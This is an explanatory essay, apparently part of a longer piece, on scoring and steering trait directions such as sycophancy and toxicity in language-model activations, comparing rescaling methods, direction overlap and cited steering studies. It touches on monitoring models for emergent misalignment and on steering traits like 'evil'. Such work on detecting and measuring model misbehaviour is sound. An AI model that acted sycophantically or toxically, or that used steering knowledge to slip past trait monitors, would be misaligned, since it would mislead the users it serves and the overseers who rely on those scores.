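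The extremes are unstable because each comes from a single prompt. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 25 will be about 2.0 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 100 about 2.5. Writing more prompts would therefore lower everyone's rescaled scores. Because shorter prompts gave scores of larger magnitude, the maximum probably comes from a very short prompt, and a user who writes a detailed one may be unable to score close to 1.

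The extremes also depend on what Haiku will write. If it writes strongly sycophantic prompts but only mildly toxic ones, a toxicity score of 1 will represent a milder request than a sycophancy score of 1.

Zhang and colleagues use a more robust version. For each axis, they take passages from books that exemplify it, such as *Robinson Crusoe* for narrativity. They ignore the signs of the passages' scores and find the 95th percentile, q. A book with a raw score of s then gets

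50 × (1 + s / q), with s / q limited to the range from −1 to 1

If q is 0.2, for example, a raw score of 0.1 becomes 75. One unusual passage has little effect on q, and q becomes more stable as the number of passages grows. But a score of 50 corresponds to a raw score of zero, which may not be the average book's score. The limits also give every book beyond q the same score. This matters little for literary style, but a toxicity scale with the same limits might give an insult and a threat the same score.

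As a check, Zhang and colleagues compared their scores with the average ratings of three language models and found a mean correlation of 0.96 across the axes. Their test set contains only four books, so this estimate is imprecise. The correlation also can't show that the axes share a scale, because multiplying one axis's scores by a positive constant would leave its correlation with the ratings unchanged.

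### Setting the class averages at −1 and +1

One can fix both the zero point and the unit by using the examples that produced the trait direction. Braun does this with a coordinate called κ (kappa), which is −1 at the average negative example and +1 at the average positive one. If v is the difference in means and c is the point halfway between the two averages, then

κ = 2 × (a − c) · v / ‖v‖²

It is easier to calculate from projections. If s⁺ and s⁻ are the average projections of the positive and negative examples,

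κ = (2s − s⁺ − s⁻) / (s⁺ − s⁻)

The class gap is the distance between s⁻ and s⁺, which equals the length of v. A κ of 0 is halfway between the two groups, and a κ above 1 is beyond the average positive example.

Computing κ requires only the two averages, which anyone who has extracted the direction already has. These averages should come from the same layer and token position as the activation being scored. A tool that extracts its vectors from replies but scores the last token of a system prompt, for example, needs new averages from the last tokens of system prompts. Otherwise κ will partly reflect the difference between the two positions.

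Braun uses κ mainly to draw charts, and warns that it can be read as the strength of a behaviour only if the direction represents that behaviour well. Even then, the unit depends on the examples. A safety-trained model might produce only mild rudeness when asked to be toxic, but flatter without restraint when asked to be sycophantic. Mild rudeness and extravagant flattery would then both get a κ of 1 on their respective scales.

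κ also hides how noisy the measurement is. If both groups have the same spread, the standard deviation of κ within a group is 2/d′, where d′ is the measure of separation from the validation tests. When d′ is 10, the standard deviation is 0.2, so a difference of 0.4 between two replies is worth noticing. When d′ is 1, the standard deviation is 2, and a difference of 0.4 means almost nothing. Two traits can therefore have the same κ with very different reliability.

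### Comparing with a reference population

A z-score measures how far a projection is from the average of some reference population, in standard deviations:

z = (s − reference average) / reference standard deviation

A percentile is the share of the reference population with a lower score. Both require projections for a reasonably large and representative set of texts, such as 1,000 replies to ordinary questions. Unlike κ, they account for how much a trait normally varies.

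A reply's z-score depends on the population it is compared with. A slightly curt reply could be several standard deviations above average for toxicity among ordinary replies from a polite chatbot, but well below average among comments from an abusive internet forum. A high z-score therefore means that a reply is unusual for that population, and the reply may still show little of the trait.

The usual interpretation of z-scores also fits toxicity poorly. On a bell curve, only about 1 in 30,000 replies would have a z-score above 4. But if most replies are harmless and a few are very toxic, the distribution has a long upper tail. Without any assumption about its shape, we can only say that no more than 1 in 17 replies are that far above average. Percentiles don't depend on the shape, but every reply that scores above the whole reference population gets the same percentile, however far above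 it is.

Putting scores on a common scale doesn't make an inaccurate measure accurate. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) uses z-scores to combine ratings from two automatic tools that score posts on 26 psychological dimensions. The tools rate text rather than activations, but like sycophancy and toxicity scores, their ratings are on different scales. The two tools' ratings of any one dimension correlated poorly across posts, but their profiles of the same post across all 26 dimensions had an average correlation of 0.71.

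The researchers conclude that the tools capture similar relative structure. But the profiles could correlate just because both tools give some dimensions high scores in nearly every post, even if their results conflict on how one post differs from another. The same could happen with a chatbot's trait profile, so a plausible profile is weak evidence that the individual scores are right.

### Calibrating to judged behaviour

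Another approach is to translate each projection into the rating that an LLM judge would be likely to give. This requires a few hundred replies with both a projection and a rating, preferably spread over the whole range. One then fits a curve for each trait:

calibrated score = f(s), the average rating of replies whose projection is s

The curve can be a straight line or any shape that never falls as s rises. After fitting it, the developer can score new replies without running the judge. Both traits now have scores from 0 to 100 that describe what the model wrote.

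A weak correlation between projections and ratings pulls calibrated scores towards the average rating. Suppose ratings for both traits have an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 20, and a reply's projection is two standard deviations above average for each. If the correlation is 0.9 for toxicity and 0.5 for sycophancy, a straight-line fit gives scores of 56 for toxicity and 40 for sycophancy. The 16-point gap arises entirely because the sycophancy projection predicts ratings less accurately. A calibrated score should therefore come with a range of likely ratings.

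Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, propose a shortcut called persona-vector neutrality interpolation, or PVNI, which uses ratings at only two points. It estimates how strongly a model shows a trait by default:

1. The model answers the same questions under a trait-encouraging prompt, a trait-discouraging prompt and a neutral prompt.
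2. A judge rates the encouraged and discouraged replies from 0 to 100, which gives the average ratings r⁺ and r⁻. It doesn't rate the neutral replies.
3. The researchers average the activations for each kind of prompt, giving h⁺, h⁻ and h⁰, and compute the trait vector v = h⁺ − h⁻.
4. They calculate how far the neutral average lies along the line from h⁻ to h⁺, then take the rating at the same point between r⁻ and r⁺.

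In symbols,

w = (h⁰ − h⁻) · v / ‖v‖², limited to the range from 0 to 1

score = r⁻ + w × (r⁺ − r⁻)

If the average ratings are 10 and 90 and w is 0.25, the score is 10 + 0.25 × 80 = 30. Before the limits apply, w equals (κ + 1)/2, provided w and κ use the same class averages. So PVNI in effect computes κ for the neutral activation and rescales it so that −1 and 1 become the judge's two average ratings.

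Ma and colleagues tested PVNI on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They repeated each measurement with ten sets of questions and compared PVNI with a method in which a judge rates free-form answers. In Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, the standard deviation across the sets was 0.4 to 2.5 points for PVNI and 0.5 to 15.3 points for the judged answers.

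But a stable score can still be wrong, and the two methods sometimes disagreed widely. For neuroticism in Llama-3-8B, PVNI gave 32 and the judged answers gave 12. For conscientiousness, they gave 87 and 98, which made it the model's third-strongest trait by PVNI and its strongest by the judged answers.

One possible explanation is that ratings don't rise in a straight line between the two ends. If they stay low most of the way and then rise steeply, a straight line will overstate the trait in the middle. Ma and colleagues could test this with little extra work by having the judge rate the neutral replies, which the model has already written. They acknowledge that neutral behaviour may not lie on the line between the extremes, and that a different judge could change the absolute scores. Their main claim is that PVNI varies less between prompts.

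The limits on w also mean that a model that is more toxic by default than under the toxic prompt would get the same score as one that is equally toxic in both conditions. A polite chatbot seems unlikely to be more toxic by default, but this could easily happen after harmful fine-tuning.

### One reply on five scales

To see how much the choice of scale matters, we can return to the reply with projections of 6 and 2. The other figures are also invented:

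| | Sycophancy | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Projection of the reply | 6 | 2 |
| Highest projection from synthetic prompts | 12 | 8 |
| Average projections of negative and positive examples | 2 and 10 | −4 and 6 |
| Average and standard deviation of ordinary replies | 5 and 2 | −2 and 1 |
| Judge's average ratings of negative and positive examples | 5 and 85 | 2 and 32 |

For simplicity, suppose the judge's ratings rise in a straight line, so the PVNI formula also works for this one reply. The weights w are then 0.5 for sycophancy and 0.6 for toxicity.

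| Scale | Sycophancy | Toxicity | Higher score | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw projection | 6 | 2 | Sycophancy | How far does the activation extend along each direction? |
| Share of the extreme | 6 / 12 = 0.50 | 2 / 8 = 0.25 | Sycophancy | How close is it to the highest score that a prompt produced? |
| κ | (12 − 12) / 8 = 0 | (4 − 2) / 10 = 0.2 | Toxicity | Where is it between the negative and positive examples? |
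| z-score | (6 − 5) / 2 = 0.5 | (2 + 2) / 1 = 4 | Toxicity | How unusual is it among ordinary replies? |
| Calibrated rating | 5 + 0.5 × 80 = 45 | 2 + 0.6 × 30 = 20 | Sycophancy | How strongly would the judge say it shows each trait? |

The ranking changes twice, first between the share of the extreme and κ, because κ corrects the zero point. Both averages for sycophancy are above zero, so a projection of 6 is only halfway between them. The toxicity averages lie on either side of zero, and a projection of 2 is slightly more than halfway.

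Toxicity's lead over sycophancy is larger in z-scores because ordinary replies vary little in toxicity. This reply is four standard deviations above average for toxicity but typical for sycophancy.

The calibrated ratings reverse the ranking again because the positive examples of toxicity are only mildly rude, while those of sycophancy flatter heavily. The judge rates them 32 and 85 on average. A toxicity score 60 per cent of the way to the positive examples therefore converts to a lower rating than a sycophancy score that is halfway there.

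Each of the five scores correctly measures something different. Z-scores suit a developer who wants an alarm for unusual behaviour, and in this case they are a reason to look into the toxicity. Calibrated ratings are better for telling a user what the reply is like, because a user would probably take "toxicity: 4 standard deviations" to mean abuse when the reply is only a little rude. κ is most useful for checking a vector or choosing how hard to steer. The share of the extreme is of little use unless no other data are available.

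It helps if developers publish the figures used to calculate their scores, whatever scale they use. A reader can convert any of the scores into the others using the first table, but not from "0.50 for sycophancy and 0.25 for toxicity" alone.

### Steering coefficients have the same problem

A steering coefficient of 2 need not be an equally strong push for two traits. Adding the raw difference-in-means vector v with a coefficient of k changes κ by

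2 × (kv · v) / ‖v‖² = 2k

A coefficient of 1 therefore moves any trait by its whole class gap. But many researchers first scale the vector to length 1. Adding this unit vector with a coefficient of k changes κ by 2k / ‖v‖, so the change depends on the trait's ‖v‖. In the example, the class gaps are 8 for sycophancy and 10 for toxicity, so adding the unit vector with a coefficient of 4 covers 50 per cent of the sycophancy gap and 40 per cent of the toxicity gap.

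Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, avoid this by using vectors half as long as the class gap. In these "centroid units", a coefficient of 1 changes κ by 1. They tested the method on the Big Five traits in 14 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, raising the coefficient until the text stopped being fluent. They point out that with unit vectors the best coefficient could be in the thousands, which a search between 0.4 and 1.5 would miss.

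They then measured how each trait changed between no steering and the best coefficient in 13 of the models, leaving out the smallest Gemma model because steering almost never worked on it. A straight line fitted 89 per cent of the 130 curves with an R² of at least 0.85, which is encouraging for anyone who wants predictable control. However, the classifiers that scored the text during these searches were trained on the same statements that produced the vectors, so their scores may be biased towards the changes that the vectors cause.

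The best steering coefficient could also be large. For openness in Gemma 3 12B, it was 8, which moves activations by four times the class gap. So, at least for steering, the average positive example is not the upper limit of a trait.

Search ranges can affect whether steering seems worthwhile. Blas and colleagues found that their vectors beat a strong prompting method in 11 of the 14 models, whereas an earlier study with a similar procedure had found prompting better. They attribute the difference to their calibrated units and wider search, but they also changed how they built and applied the vectors, so the units may explain only part of the difference.

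A different solution is to set the push as a fraction of the activation's length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses the rule

a′ = a + k‖a‖u

with k between 0 and 1. A k of 0.2 always adds a vector one fifth as long as the activation, in any layer or model. This is useful because activations vary considerably in length between layers and model families. It doesn't make the push comparable between traits, however. If the activation has length 20, a k of 0.2 adds a vector of length 4, which again covers 50 per cent of the sycophancy gap and 40 per cent of the toxicity gap.

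Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, show how raw coefficients can make comparisons between models misleading. They steered Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters towards concepts such as Paris. With the layer and raw coefficient fixed, steering seemed to work better in larger models. But the raw vector's length varied between 12 and 27 per cent of the activation's length, with no clear relationship to model size, so the same coefficient changed the models' activations by different proportions.

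When Wu and colleagues measured steering strength as a fraction of the activation's length and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts, they found no significant trend with model size. The estimated effect still rose by 0.31 for each doubling in size, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.11 to 0.73, so the data neither show nor rule out that larger models are easier to steer. Changing only the measure of success also made the trend insignificant, even with raw coefficients and a fixed layer. Comparing sycophancy with toxicity involves the same three choices of unit, measure and layer.

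### Ranking traits by steerability

These choices can also change which trait looks easier to steer. Braun uses a steerability measure from Tan and colleagues, the change in the logit difference per unit of the raw coefficient. One unit covers the whole class gap, so this is the effect per class gap. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) instead defines steerability as the effect per unit length of the steering vector.

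Suppose a raw coefficient of 1 raises the logit difference by 2.0 for sycophancy and 2.2 for toxicity. Toxicity is then more steerable per class gap. Dividing by the vectors' lengths reverses the ranking, giving 2.0 / 8 = 0.25 per unit length for sycophancy and 2.2 / 10 = 0.22 for toxicity. Switching from raw coefficients to κ would halve both original figures without changing their ranking.

The difference could be large in practice, because the steering vectors for Braun's 36 datasets varied widely in length. Inconsistent examples partly cancel each other out, which shortens the vector. A behaviour with a short vector will tend to rank higher when measured per unit length than when measured per class gap.

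Ranking by effect per class gap suits someone who will use the vectors without rescaling them. Ranking by effect per unit length is better for comparing how sensitive the model is to each direction, because it separates sensitivity from the consistency of the examples.

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares steering methods by adjusting each method's strength until the average concept score reaches a chosen value. This is a fair way to compare two methods for steering the same concept. Giving sycophancy and toxicity the same target score would not make them comparable, because we would already need to know which sycophancy score is equivalent to which toxicity score.

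It is often better to ignore the coefficient and compare the largest change in each trait that the model can reach while its text remains fluent. Blas and colleagues use a similar method. They stop raising the coefficient when average fluency falls below 95 per cent of its original level, or when more than 5 per cent of replies fall below 90 per cent of that level, and then compare the strongest remaining effects. This also works for methods that rotate activations instead of adding a vector, and so have no comparable coefficient. But the changes are still measured in points on a trait scale, and a trait that starts near the top has little room to rise.

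### Why no rescaling gives a shared unit of severity

Sycophancy and toxicity are different traits, so their scores can't be converted into each other the way Celsius can be converted to Fahrenheit, where both scales measure temperature. If a reply has calibrated ratings of 45 for sycophancy and 20 for toxicity, we can't conclude that its flattery is worse than its rudeness, because nothing establishes that a point on one scale equals a point on the other.

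To put sycophancy and toxicity scores on a common scale, we need information that compares the two traits directly. More data ranking replies on each trait separately wouldn't help. Even if we knew the exact order of all replies on each trait, we could stretch or shift either scale without changing its order, and so make any given reply look more sycophantic than toxic or the reverse.

A developer could put the two scores on a common scale by showing people pairs of replies, one sycophantic and one toxic, and asking which would do more harm. If people are evenly split between a reply rated 60 for sycophancy and one rated 15 for toxicity, those two ratings are about equally severe. Enough comparisons would link the two scales, but the combined scale would measure harm, and it would depend on who made the comparisons and where the model was used. For example, flattery may be a minor annoyance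 from a cooking assistant but dangerous from a chatbot that advises people on their medication.

Human personality tests have the same limitation. Many use norm-referenced scores, which compare a person with a reference group. Someone at the 90th percentile for neuroticism and the 60th for extraversion is more unusual for their neuroticism than for their extraversion, but they aren't necessarily more neurotic than extraverted, because the two percentiles come from separate rankings.

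The format of a score can cause confusion too. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) describes the difficulty of collecting Big Five results that people had posted online. The results came from different questionnaires and were given as raw scores, percentages or percentiles, with ranges that included 1 to 5, 0 to 100 and −100 to 100. These formats aren't interchangeable. A score of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 is 75 per cent of the way up the scale, but it is at the 50th percentile if half of all people score below it.

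Norms are harder to establish for trait directions than for people. Thousands of people can answer the same questionnaire and form one reference group. But Llama and Qwen have different activation spaces, so a projection of 6 in one has no fixed relationship to a projection of 6 in the other. A reference group for raw projections therefore has to consist of texts or personas measured in a single model.

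When the model changes, a developer who builds a new reference population from each version's own replies will always get an average z-score of 0, even if every reply has become more sycophantic. A safer reference population is a fixed set of texts run through both versions, with a trait direction that works in each. Suppose the fixed texts average 5 in the old version and 8 in the new one, with a standard deviation of 2 in both. If the old version's own replies average 5 and the new version's average 10, the average z-score rises from 0 to 1. Three points of the five-point rise in the raw average come from a shift in the scale, and only the other two suggest the replies have become more sycophantic.

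## When trait directions overlap

If a chatbot's sycophancy and toxicity directions overlap, a single change can raise both scores. When both scores rise after an update, the model may therefore have got worse in only one way.

### One push, two scores

Let u and w be trait directions of length 1 with a cosine similarity of r. Moving an activation a by a distance d along u gives a + du, and its score on the other trait becomes

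w · (a + du) = w · a + d(w · u) = w · a + rd

If two trait directions are unit vectors with dot product r, moving an activation d units along one changes its score on the other by rd. For example, if the sycophancy direction is (1, 0) and the toxicity direction is (0.6, 0.8), r is 0.6. Moving 5 units along the sycophancy direction then raises the sycophancy score by 5 and the toxicity score by 3, although nothing specific to toxicity has changed. If r were −0.6, the toxicity score would fall by 3 instead.

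Overlap also changes the effect of adding two vectors at once. Adding u and w, each with a coefficient of 1, raises each score by 1 + r. *ORBIT* (2026), a method for steering several traits together, reports a cosine of −0.45 between its vectors for concise and expert tones, and 0.46 between those for casual and empathetic tones. If the vectors in each pair had equal lengths, the same coefficients would raise each score by 0.55 for the first pair and 1.46 for the second.

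### Removing the shared part

The usual remedy is to subtract from one direction its projection onto the other:

w′ = w − (w · u)u

In the example, this turns the toxicity direction into (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8), or (0, 1) after rescaling to length 1. Moving along the sycophancy direction no longer affects the toxicity score. But one could just as well keep the toxicity direction whole and subtract from sycophancy, which gives (0.64, −0.48), or (0.8, −0.6) after rescaling. The activation (4, 3) then gets quite different scores:

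| Treatment of the shared part | Sycophancy | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Count it in both | 4 | 4.8 |
| Keep sycophancy whole | 4 | 3 |
| Keep toxicity whole | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| Solve for both amounts | 1.75 | 3.75 |

The geometry can't tell us which trait the shared part belongs to. If it is enthusiasm, for example, it arguably belongs to neither.

The last row treats the traits equally by writing the activation as a mixture, 1.75 × (1, 0) + 3.75 × (0.6, 0.8). If the original scores are s for sycophancy and t for toxicity, the amounts are

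sycophancy = (s − rt) / (1 − r²), toxicity = (t − rs) / (1 − r²)

The order of the traits no longer matters, but the amount of each trait is noisier than its original score. If activations are equally noisy in every direction, the noise grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − r²), where r is the cosine between the two trait directions. This factor is 1.25 when r is 0.6 and about 2 when r is 0.87.

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, use coordinates like these for steering, mostly in Llama 2 7B Chat. One of their examples is a chatbot for psychotherapy that should be warm without being sycophantic:

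| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Subtract sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Add warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, by plain addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, in the new coordinates | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Both, setting each coordinate to a target | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Subtracting sycophancy more than halved warmth, so a developer who checked only the sycophancy score would have made the chatbot much colder without noticing. The new coordinates recovered part of the loss, though it is less clear why. According to the printed formulas, changing one coordinate still moves the activation along that trait's original vector, so the improvement over plain addition must come from how far the activation moves along each vector.

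Removing the overlap between two trait directions may not stop steering one trait from changing the other. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) subtracted the direction of an untargeted behaviour from a steering vector at every layer. The corrected vector still produced the targeted behaviour, but it could also produce the untargeted one, at rates of up to 80 per cent. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), no two of the five steering vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.086, yet steering one trait still changed others. Later layers can turn activation changes in different directions into similar behaviour.

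### A shared departure from the assistant

Many trait directions may overlap because they all partly measure how far the model is from its usual character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, and averaged the activations over each role's responses. Although the activations have thousands of entries, 4 to 19 principal components accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between roles. The first component had roles such as bard and ghost at one end and roles such as reviewer and consultant at the other, and the default assistant was close to the reviewers and consultants.

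They then repeated the analysis with 240 traits and again found a space with few dimensions. One end of its first component had traits such as conscientious, methodical and calm, and the other had flippant, mercurial and bitter.

A component like this can make unrelated traits appear to move together. Suppose two trait directions each have a cosine of 0.5 with it, and their remaining parts are at right angles to each other. The cosine between the two directions is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and moving the activations 10 units along the component raises both trait scores by 5. A chatbot that took on a sarcastic persona could score higher on dozens of traits for this reason alone.

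Persona vectors seem especially prone to overlap, since researchers build them by asking the model to play a part. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) breaks persona vectors into simpler features, and finds one for dramatic, philosophical prose among the ten closest to each of the evil and hallucination vectors. This may be a general role-play feature. Steering vectors can also share unwanted effects. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) isolates the part of each vector that makes a model less safe, and finds that this part is similar, though not identical, across three behaviours.

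### How close are sycophancy and toxicity?

Published cosines between sycophancy and toxicity directions are hard to find. The nearest figures are in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026), which extracts directions for seven traits, including sycophancy and harmlessness, from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Cosines between desirable and undesirable traits ranged from −0.20 to −0.45. If sycophancy counts as undesirable, its cosine with the reversed harmlessness direction is between 0.20 and 0.45. But the harmlessness prompts contrast a safe, responsible AI with one that has no safety constraints, so the reversed direction is probably closer to recklessness than to abuse.

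Nghiem and colleagues also found that trait scores rise and fall together. When they fine-tuned the models, a single component explained 78.6 per cent of the variation in how the seven scores changed. After they corrected for the overlap between the directions, one component still explained 67 to 98 per cent, depending on the model, so overlap alone can't explain why the scores moved together.

More indirect evidence comes from *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2025), which compared a sycophancy vector with vectors for six personality traits in small Llama and Qwen models. Sycophancy was closest to extraversion. It was also noticeably similar to honesty-humility, which is odd because people who score low on that trait tend to flatter others to get what they want. The results are preliminary, and the researchers want more varied examples to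 reduce unwanted overlap between the vectors.

The amount of overlap also depends on the model. In *Persona Non Grata* (2026), the average cosine between different trait vectors was 0.215 in Qwen3.5-9B and 0.146 in Qwen3.5-27B, but 0.090 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.078 in Gemma-3-27B. An average can be low because large positive and negative values cancel out, so developers need to measure the cosine for their own pair of traits in their own model.

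### How much overlap shows up in behaviour

Some of Feng and colleagues' personality vectors for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct overlap considerably, although the paper describes them as approximately orthogonal, meaning nearly at right angles. The vectors for calm and dependable have a cosine of 0.75, those for outgoing and careless 0.64, and those for nervous and careless 0.60. The researchers attribute these overlaps to associations and stereotypes in the training text.

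They tested the last of these pairs by adding only the nervousness vector and having a judge rate both traits:

| Coefficient | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6.6 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 96.8 | 18.2 |

As the coefficient on the nervousness vector increased from 0 to 2, the nervousness rating rose by 83.8 points and the carelessness rating by 15.4, or 18 per cent as much. This small side effect is reassuring for steering, but the overlap is worrying for measurement. If the two vectors are about equally long, a coefficient of 2 on the nervousness vector moves activations 1.2 times the length of the carelessness vector along the carelessness direction. Adding the carelessness vector with a coefficient of 1 moves them less far, yet it raised the carelessness rating to 83.8. The projection would therefore have suggested that the model was very careless,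 although the judge rated it only slightly careless.

Feng and colleagues also report that side effects add up. The inventiveness vector alone raised carelessness by 0.7 points, and the nervousness vector alone raised it by 7.7. Together they raised it by 8.4, exactly the sum, but this result comes from one combination at one strength.

The paper's main evidence for independence is a test that held the outgoing vector at a coefficient of 1 and varied the compassionate vector from −1 to 2. At layer 20, agreeableness rose by 13.1 points and extraversion by only 1.9. But that ratio, 15 per cent, is close to the 18 per cent for nervousness and carelessness, which overlap heavily. The agreeableness and extraversion ratings also both started above 84, so neither had much room to rise.

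### Steering two traits at once

Adding two vectors together can also weaken the traits they are meant to produce. Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B, adding both vectors at layer 20 with a coefficient of 2.5 each. They compared each trait's rating with the highest rating it reached when steered alone, and sorted the pairs into three groups:

- **Constructive:** both traits are rated at least 50, and neither falls by more than 20 points.
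- **Dominant:** one trait is rated at least 50, while the other falls by more than 20 points.
- **Destructive:** both traits fall by more than 20 points.

The rules overlap. If one trait falls from 90 to 60 and the other from 80 to 40, the pair is both dominant and destructive, so the exact counts depend on which rule takes priority. In total, 64 pairs were constructive, 67 dominant and 40 destructive:

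| Traits in the pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable | 35 | 45 | 40 |

Every destructive pair consisted of two steerable traits. Zeng and colleagues conclude that natural traits, which are already strong without steering, act as anchors. This is plausible, but a model that shows a trait strongly without steering is unlikely to lose 20 points on it, so the pattern partly follows from the definitions.

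Destructive pairs had an average cosine of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for constructive pairs and −0.02 for dominant ones. Vectors that cancel each other out should have negative cosines, so cancellation probably doesn't explain the destructive pairs. The researchers' examples also include angry with evil, which hardly contradict each other. More likely, the combined push is too strong. For vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.24, two coefficients of 2.5 move the activation as far along each direction as a single coefficient of 3.1 would, and further still in total. Repeating the test with smaller coefficients would show whether the traits conflict.

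Evil and sycophantic were also a destructive pair, which is about as close as the study comes to steering sycophancy and toxicity together. This isn't enough to conclude that a model can't be both flattering and abusive, because Zeng and colleagues tested each pair at only one layer and one strength, without repeated samples to estimate the uncertainty.

### Why behaviour doesn't pick out one vector

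So far, the calculations have assumed that each trait has a particular vector whose angle to other vectors means something. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a vector's effect on behaviour can't establish this. Their proof is short:

1. For a small push, the change in the model's logits is approximately αJv. Here v is the steering vector, α is the coefficient, and J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each logit changes per small change in each entry of the activation.
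2. Suppose the later layers ignore some direction n, so that Jn = 0.
3. Then J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv, so v and v + n have the same effect on the logits.
4. The same is true for any multiple of n, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect as v.

The proof explicitly assumes that the model is smooth enough for the approximation in step 1, that the prompts are varied enough for different levels of a trait to produce distinguishable activations, and that steering can affect the output. It also needs a direction n that has no effect on the logits, and these assumptions don't guarantee that one exists. A model has many more logits than an activation has entries, so every direction could affect at least one logit. The Jacobian also varies from prompt to prompt, and n would have to have no effect on the logits for any of the prompts.

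For example, suppose that the later layers don't use the third entry of any activation, and that the steering vectors for two traits are (3, 4, 0) and (4, −3, 0). Their cosine is 0. Changing both third entries to 12 leaves their effects on the output the same but raises the cosine to 144/169, or 0.85. Changing one to 12 and the other to −12 makes the cosine −0.85. The same two steering effects can therefore come from vectors that overlap strongly, don't overlap or are strongly opposed.

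The experiments support a weaker conclusion than the proof does. Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct towards five traits, including politeness and agreeableness. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector usually changed the trait scores by less than 0.2 standard deviations. But when the added vector was as long as the steering vector, it shifted the logits by 54 to 105 per cent as much as the steering had, so it clearly affected the later layers even if the trait scores hardly changed.

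One comparison used difference-in-means vectors and vectors from principal component analysis for the same traits. The cosine similarities between them ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores under the two vectors differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. Two vectors with little effect on the trait would also produce similar scores.

The size of the ignored part of the space is also unclear. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that it makes up about 94 per cent of Llama's activation space, because activations from 200 prompts varied along only about 60 directions. But 200 activations can't vary along more than 199 directions, so they would show no variation in most of a 4,096-dimensional space, whatever the model did. Pushing activations along a direction where they rarely vary could also still affect the output, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown that the directions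 with little variation are the same as those that don't affect the output.

Even so, their argument is a good reason not to read too much into a cosine. The examples do determine a difference-in-means vector, so the cosine between two such vectors describes how two sets of examples differ. It doesn't show whether the vectors have similar effects, and testing that requires steering with each and rating both traits. It also makes sense to compare only vectors made with the same method, since changing the method can change the angle more than changing the trait does.

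### Directions on a curved surface

All of this also assumes that a trait has the same direction throughout the activation space. Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) argue in *PersonaManifold* that personas lie on a curved surface. If so, a straight line between two personas can pass through regions that don't correspond to any realistic persona, just as a straight line from London to Sydney passes through the Earth.

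Researchers gave about 2,000 personas to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and averaged each persona's activations over answers to 40 questions. They estimated that these averages lie on a surface with 15 to 23 dimensions. To test whether the surface's curvature matters, they took 10,000 sets of three personas, in which the second behaves much like the first and the third behaves very differently. They then checked how often each measure of distance placed the second persona closer to the first than the third, which guessing would get right half the time.

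| Distance | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 62.1% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Straight line, with directions rescaled by how much personas vary along them | 64.3% | 63.9% | 63.0% |
| Shortest path through neighbouring personas, also rescaled | 68.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |

About a third to two fifths of the improvement came from rescaling alone, which doesn't require curvature. The rest is evidence for a curved surface, although paths through neighbouring personas might also help by reducing noise. The improvement was 11 to 12 points for the quarter of pairs whose paths bent most, and 1 to 1.5 points for the quarter whose paths were nearly straight. The best measure was still wrong about a third of the time, even on sets chosen to have a clear answer.

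The test compares whole personas, so it doesn't show that sycophancy or toxicity follows a curve. Single traits look closer to linear, since Feng and colleagues found correlations above 0.9 between the steering coefficient and the personality score for most of their vectors. A curved surface can also be nearly flat over short distances, so one direction may work well enough for small changes to an ordinary assistant.

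The cosine between the sycophancy and toxicity directions may differ across very different personas. If it is 0.1 for the default assistant and 0.5 for a sarcastic pirate, a correction based on the assistant would leave most of the pirate's overlap in place. Anyone who scores both personas should therefore measure the cosine for each.

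## Showing trait scores to users and using them in training

A user might rewrite a prompt after learning from a trait score that it makes a chatbot sycophantic, and a developer might train a model to score lower. Researchers have tried both showing scores to users and using them in training, with mixed results.

### A chart for people designing chatbots

Karny and colleagues asked 80 people in the United States to design a chatbot for emotional support. Each person wrote a system prompt and predicted how strongly the chatbot would show each of eight traits. The website then showed 42 of them a circular chart of their prompt's trait scores, rescaled by the most extreme scores from synthetic prompts. The other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone had ten minutes to chat with their chatbot and could go back to edit the prompt.

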